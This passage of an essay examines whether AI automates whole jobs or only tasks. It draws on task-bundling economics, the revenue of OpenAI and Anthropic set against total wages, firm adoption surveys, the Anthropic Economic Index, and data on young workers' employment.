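Economists use the same multiplication as in the earlier calculation of the chance of a faultless day to work out what each step is worth. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's explanation that making some steps more reliable raises the value of the human steps that remain. If a product has ten steps and nine of them have a quality of 0.9, a person who improves the tenth from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the quality of the product by 0.04. If machines have already brought the other nine steps up to 0.99, the same improvement adds 0.09,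 more than twice as much.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that a worker who hands over some tasks has more time for the others. Suppose the support agent divides her day equally between answering tickets and investigating faults, and the quality of each equals the share of the day she spends on it. A day's work is worth $1,000 if both are perfect. The table shows what happens as AI takes over, ignoring the cost of the AI.

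| Who does the work | Quality of tickets | Quality of investigation | Value of the day's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does both | 0.5 | 0.5 | $250 |
| AI answers tickets, agent investigates | 0.9 | 1.0 | $900 |
| AI does both, but investigates badly | 0.9 | 0.2 | $180 |
| AI does both well | 0.9 | 0.9 | $810 |

While the AI is bad at investigating, the human agent adds $720 a day, nearly three times what she added before automation. Once the AI's skill at investigating reaches 0.9, she adds only $90. If her wage is $200 a day, the firm would dismiss her even though she still investigates better than the AI.

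Her dismissal would also come suddenly. With these numbers, the firm keeps her until the AI's investigations reach a quality of about 0.78, and then no longer needs her. Gans and Goldfarb similarly find that firms can automate in jumps even when machines improve smoothly, and that a firm may have to automate several tasks together for automation to be profitable. An AI can also be worth using on a task it does worse than the agent. If it answered tickets at a quality of only 0.4, compared with her 0.5, the day's work would still be worth $400 because she could spend the whole day investigating.

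Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way. This offers some reassurance to workers whose remaining tasks AI does badly. But the agent's higher value in the example did not mean her job was safe, since she was worth most to the firm just before the AI learned the rest of her work.

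A worker's pay also doesn't necessarily rise with her value to the firm. If many people can do the remaining tasks, the firm can hire someone cheaper. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes research by Autor and Neil Thompson on two kinds of clerk who lost similar routine tasks to computers. Wages rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson argue that pay rises when automation removes the less expert part of a job and falls when it removes the more expert part. Employment tends to move the other way, because fewer people are qualified for the expert work that remains. Workers in the same occupation can also fare differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models people with different mixes of skills and finds that changes in a job's tasks have large and uneven effects on earnings.

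### Splitting the job

A firm can also give the automated tasks to AI and turn the rest into a smaller job. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026) that the effect of AI depends on both which tasks it can do and how much it costs to separate tasks from each other. If separation is cheap, AI takes part of the job and the human role narrows. If it is expensive, the tasks stay together and AI assists the person who does them. Garicano makes the same argument in *The task is not the job*, on his blog Silicon Continent.

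A summary of a talk Garicano gave at Princeton lists several reasons for keeping a job's tasks together. The tasks may need careful timing, the firm may only be able to measure their joint result, or one task may provide knowledge that is useful for another. The last reason applies to the support agent, who notices that forty complaints share a cause because she has read them. If AI answers all the routine tickets, the person left to investigate faults may not see the pattern unless the AI reports it.

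Garicano uses radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists, but radiology is now among the highest-paid specialties in medicine and is hiring at record levels. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases, so a system that only reads scans doesn't replace them.

Travel agents are a less clear example. The remaining agents earn more, which the blog post attributes to machines taking over the weaker part of their work. But a Silicon Continent reader objects that the lowest earners may have left the profession, which would raise the average even if nobody's pay rose.

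How a machine fits into the work also affects who keeps a job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* finds that automation splits a job when the machine has a standard interface that anyone can pass work to. If operating the machine requires knowledge of the case, the person with that knowledge tends to take on a wider job. Protecting a senior job from being split can eliminate a junior one. For example, a law partner might keep all her responsibilities and use AI for the research an associate used to do.

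### Changing the work to fit the machine

Firms can automate a job without training AI to do everything people did in it. Sometimes it is cheaper to let AI do a step badly than to bring in a person. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) studies work that consists of a sequence of steps, and shows that a firm may give AI a step that people do better if AI also does the steps around it.

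Handovers are one possible reason. Suppose AI can do the first and last steps of a three-step report for $1 each, and the middle step for $3 once the cost of its mistakes is included. A person can do the middle step for $2. But if each handover between AI and the person costs another $2, the report costs $8 with her and $5 with AI alone. Demirer and colleagues find that patterns of automation fit their model, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

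A firm can also change a task so that an existing model can do it. The hundred laboratories with different slides would lose $3 million in total if each trained its own model. If they instead agreed on one way to prepare slides, and switching cost each of them $5,000, they could share a $50,000 pipeline and come out $1.45 million ahead over five years. The model still couldn't read the old slides, but the laboratories would no longer make them. This wouldn't always work, because some laboratories presumably have scientific reasons for preparing slides differently.

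AT&T had to reorganise in this way before it could replace its telephone operators. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that connecting calls was so closely tied to the rest of the business that AT&T had to adapt the business and the switching machines to each other. Even then, automatic switching paid only in larger markets, as one would expect when the fixed cost is high. Callers took over part of the operators' work by dialling numbers themselves, so the machines didn't need to recognise spoken requests.

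The work left over from several jobs can also be combined into one job. If ten support agents each have 10% of their work left, the shop may need only one person to handle all the exceptions. Nine jobs would then disappear, although AI had fully automated none of them. Even if Patel is right that trained skills never cover everything an agent does, most of these agents would still lose their jobs.

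This works best when exceptions arrive steadily and can each be understood on their own. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) lists seven ways in which AI changes jobs. In one, people are left to handle exceptions and supervise the AI. In another, firms reverse or redesign automation because quality or reliability has fallen too low. At the computer-parts shop, one person might cope with the exceptions in an ordinary week, but not with forty angry customers at once who all have the same faulty power supply.

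## Economic data: revenue, adoption and employment

If AI could already do whole jobs, firms would presumably pay a great deal for it, and Patel used this in a December 2025 essay to test what models can do. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he reasoned that models with the same abilities would bring in trillions in revenue. AI developers were earning a tiny fraction of that. He also says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It didn't, and he concluded that he had misjudged what the work requires.

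Patel rejects the common reply that firms are slow to adopt anything new, calling it an excuse for abilities AI lacks. He quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled, enterprising immigrants find a place in the economy immediately and thinks general AI could do the same. Patel adds that hiring people is riskier than copying a tested model, because an employer can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones.

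Amodei told Patel that adoption is "fast, but not infinitely fast". A firm needs legal and security approval, and may also have to change its permissions or rewrite an old program that checks code before release. A model can do the rewriting, but someone has to ask it to. Individual developers and start-ups therefore adopt a product like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many months before a large food company does. Amodei could also respond to the comparison with immigrants by saying that firms have a routine for giving new employees a contract, a password and a manager, but not for setting up an agent.

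Amodei agrees with Patel that today's models don't amount to general AI, and says everyone in Washington would know if his "country of geniuses" existed. He is less sure how soon trillions in revenue would follow, and suggests one or two years, or five at the very most. Patel expects firms to adopt such a system faster than they hire people. Nobody can test these predictions before the system exists, but current data can show how quickly firms adopt the models they have.

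### Revenue compared with wages

Patel wrote that developers' revenue was four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) too low, but the gap was closer to three orders of magnitude. OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar (cited in Financial Express, *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*, 2026). Amodei put Anthropic's at $9 to $10 billion. The two figures total about $30 billion. Wages of $10 trillion are 333 times that total, and the $50 trillion that Patel gave Amodei as the world's total wages is about 1,700 times.

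Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The $50 trillion paid in wages is about 11,000 times as much, but this gap of four orders of magnitude leaves out OpenAI and compares one company's revenue with everyone's wages, including those of manual workers.

Revenue has grown about fourfold since then.

| | End of 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Basis of the newer figure |
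|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | over $20 billion | about $50 billion | Friar for September; unnamed sources for November |
| Anthropic | $9–10 billion | $68 billion | Third-quarter revenue from a company filing, times four |
| Both | about $30 billion | about $118 billion | Sum of the two |
| $10 trillion in wages ÷ revenue | 333 | 85 | |
| $50 trillion in wages ÷ revenue | 1,667 | 424 | |

Anthropic's figure is more reliable than OpenAI's. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) takes the quarter's revenue of $16.96 billion from the prospectus that Anthropic amended in November, before going public. OpenAI's November figure comes from anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times published as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The sources said OpenAI's annualised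 revenue had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's expectations for the quarter.

An annualised figure, or run rate, projects recent sales over a whole year. The measure is informal, and a company can base it on a quarter, a month or even a single day (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026). For its run rate, OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to one unnamed person cited in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Multiplying that by four, as for Anthropic, gives an annualised $40 billion for OpenAI and $108 billion for the two companies together.

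OpenAI's run rate in September was about $50 billion, but it was widely thought to be about $70 billion because investors had confused these methods. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that they had applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI and added 70% growth to a starting figure of $40 billion.

### The two forecasts

In December 2025 Patel expected that by 2030 developers would have made significant progress on continual learning and models would start earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but would not have automated all knowledge work. His revenue forecast now looks cautious, because revenue needs to grow by only 14% a year from $118 billion to reach $200 billion by the end of 2030. Patel also wrote that models were becoming more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. That claim is harder to defend after a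 year in which revenue quadrupled. If revenue reaches hundreds of billions of dollars well before models can learn on the job, continual learning will have mattered less to revenue than he thought.

Amodei made the much bolder claim to Patel that broad training and in-context learning are enough to generate trillions of dollars in revenue, even if models never learn on the job. For OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $1 trillion by the end of 2030, their revenue would have to grow by about 71% a year. They grew far faster than that in 2026 as a whole, but OpenAI didn't grow at all in October and November. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, although 47% a quarter would still increase its revenue nearly fivefold over a year.

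In February Amodei said he wouldn't buy computing power on the assumption that Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year and reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If revenue came to $800 billion instead, he said, the company would go bankrupt. Since then Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, though only about $70 billion of it is due within 12 months. So the company is betting on a lot more growth, which could come whether its customers automate whole jobs or only parts of them.

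### Why revenue can't separate tasks from jobs

Anthropic's customers mostly pay based on how much they use its models, and Anthropic expects this to continue, according to its prospectus. Suppose ten shops each employ ten support agents. Anthropic earns the same whether every shop uses AI to answer a tenth of its tickets or one shop uses it for all its tickets and the other nine don't use it. But in the first case every agent may still have a job, while in the second AI has replaced ten people.

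The price of AI matters too, because developers can earn far less for AI's work than people would be paid to do it. One of DAYJOB's healthcare assignments would cost $680 if a professional took 13.6 hours at $50 an hour, compared with about $7 for an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5. If AI did work worth $10 trillion in wages at that ratio, its developers would earn only about $100 billion, roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now. Even if each success took four attempts, they would earn about $400 billion.

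AI is doing far less work than that, since Opus 5.5 failed about three-quarters of those assignments and people would have to check the rest. But the example shows that a 100-fold gap between revenue and wages doesn't prove that models can't do the work. Competition also pushes prices down. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI regained ground in 2026 partly through aggressive price cuts. Patel could reply that firms would buy far more work at such low prices. They probably would, though perhaps not a hundred times as much.

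Low revenue is therefore weaker evidence against ability than Patel suggests. High revenue is good evidence that models do something valuable, but it doesn't show how much of anyone's job they do. Customer lists are also of limited help. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a large customer builds Claude into its own product, Anthropic's accounts don't show how people use that product. OpenAI's revenue also includes payments from many consumers and, now, $3 billion a year from advertising.

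### Slow adoption or missing ability

Anthropic faces few of the obstacles Amodei describes, since it can use a model on the day it is finished and doesn't have to buy Claude or convince itself that it works. If slow approval is what holds AI back, Anthropic should already have handed whole roles over to Claude, but it still had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Nolan. This favours Patel's explanation. It isn't conclusive, because a company growing this fast may need more people even if AI takes over much of what its staff used to do.

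The timing of sales after a release could also distinguish between the two explanations. If approval is the obstacle, a customer's use of an unchanged model should keep rising for months as its lawyers and security staff finish their reviews. If ability is the obstacle, use should level off until a better model comes out. OpenAI's recent results look a little like the second pattern. Its sales jumped after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stopped growing. People who spoke to The Wall Street Journal blamed this largely on the lacklustre debut of its next model, GPT-6.2.

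But a company's sales can stall because customers prefer a rival. Forlini reports that one early tester did not recommend GPT-6.2 over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding and that Google's new Neon model was gaining market share. A proper test of the explanations would be to follow firms that had already approved a model and measure how much of each role's work the model did a year later. Total sales across all developers would be less useful than that, but more useful than OpenAI's sales alone.

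The growth in total revenue also suggests that customers can adopt AI very quickly when they want it. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) found that the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. Slow adoption is therefore a weaker explanation for why AI is still little used in some work, unless that work is in firms or fields with much stricter rules. Coding products account for a good part of the growth, and Patel had exempted programming from his complaint.

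### How widely firms use AI

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, about 18% said they used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August. The share of firms using AI rose by about a fifth, while the revenue of the two leading developers more than tripled. The two figures cover different groups, since the revenue is worldwide and includes consumers. Still, much of the revenue growth probably came from customers that already used AI and started using it more.

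The Census figure counts all firms equally, whatever their size, and counts a firm as a user whether AI drafts one email or handles every complaint. Anthropic's prospectus has more information about large firms. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier, and they include over half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. But $100,000 is roughly what one employee costs a company that size. About 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million.

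McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of firms reported any effect on earnings, and that share had not risen from a year earlier.

Slow adoption or limits on what agents can do could explain this. Firms pay for software and reorganisation before they save anything, so the agents they introduced this year may not affect earnings until next year. Or the agents may be doing isolated tasks while the same people stay on to do everything else. If the delay is the main reason, the 37% should rise noticeably in the next survey or two. Another uncertainty is that the answers come from managers, who may not know what their firm's earnings would have been without AI.

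### How much of an occupation AI is used for

None of these surveys measures how much of an occupation's work AI does. Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer by matching people's conversations with Claude to tasks in the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. In the first report (February 2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues found that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only about 4%. By January 2026, the 36% figure had risen to 49%.

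This looks much more like people using AI for particular tasks than the automation of whole occupations. But the 49% counts every task that has appeared in any of several reports, so it can only go up. Both figures also predate the current models. The Index classifies conversations by subject rather than by the user's occupation, so a tenant's request for Claude to explain a lease can count as a lawyer's task.

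The Index may also give too low a figure, because it leaves out people who use Claude's rivals for a task. A bigger problem is that people can use AI for a task without letting it do the task. A lawyer who asks for three wordings of a clause and rejects them all has used AI for drafting. To find out whether AI has taken over most of a job, one would need to know how much of the worker's time each task used to take and how often the firm now accepts AI's work without anyone redoing it.

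### Employment among young workers

If AI were replacing whole jobs in large numbers, employment should be falling in the occupations where AI is most useful. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that they had found no widespread displacement. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers.

The 19% figure is the gap in employment between more and less exposed jobs, not the share of exposed jobs that AI has eliminated. Growth in less exposed jobs can widen this gap. If employment fell from 100 to 95 in exposed jobs and rose from 100 to 117 in the others, the gap would be 19%, although exposed jobs had shrunk by only 5%.

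The Stanford team uses payroll records, which show whom firms employ. Its earlier work compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm. This is useful because bad sales or high interest rates affect a firm's whole staff, so they can't easily explain why only some of its jobs shrink. The comparison can't rule out other causes that mainly affect the exposed jobs.

Remote work might also explain why firms hire fewer beginners in exposed jobs. People do most of these jobs on a computer, so they can easily do them from home. If firms find it harder to train beginners remotely, they may hire fewer of them whether or not AI can do the work. One could check this by comparing exposed jobs done in an office with equally exposed jobs done from home. If AI is responsible, hiring of beginners should fall in both. Timing may also help separate the two explanations, since remote work spread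 in 2020 and capable chatbots only from late 2022, though firms may have been slow to change how they hire.

Wu found no rise in unemployment among graduates. This makes very large effects less likely, because graduates do much of the work that models are good at. But it doesn't contradict the Stanford result. Graduates who hoped to become programmers but took jobs in shops aren't unemployed, and neither are those who gave up looking and went back to university. Unemployment can also stay level if other parts of the economy create enough jobs to replace the ones AI removes.

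The gap is concentrated among young workers, which fits Patel's view fairly well. Someone who has just left university knows mostly what is in textbooks, which are in models' training data, while an experienced colleague also knows how the firm works. But a firm can also hire fewer beginners without fully automating any job, if AI saves its experienced staff enough time to share the beginners' work. This looks the same in the payroll data as an AI that does everything a beginner used to do.
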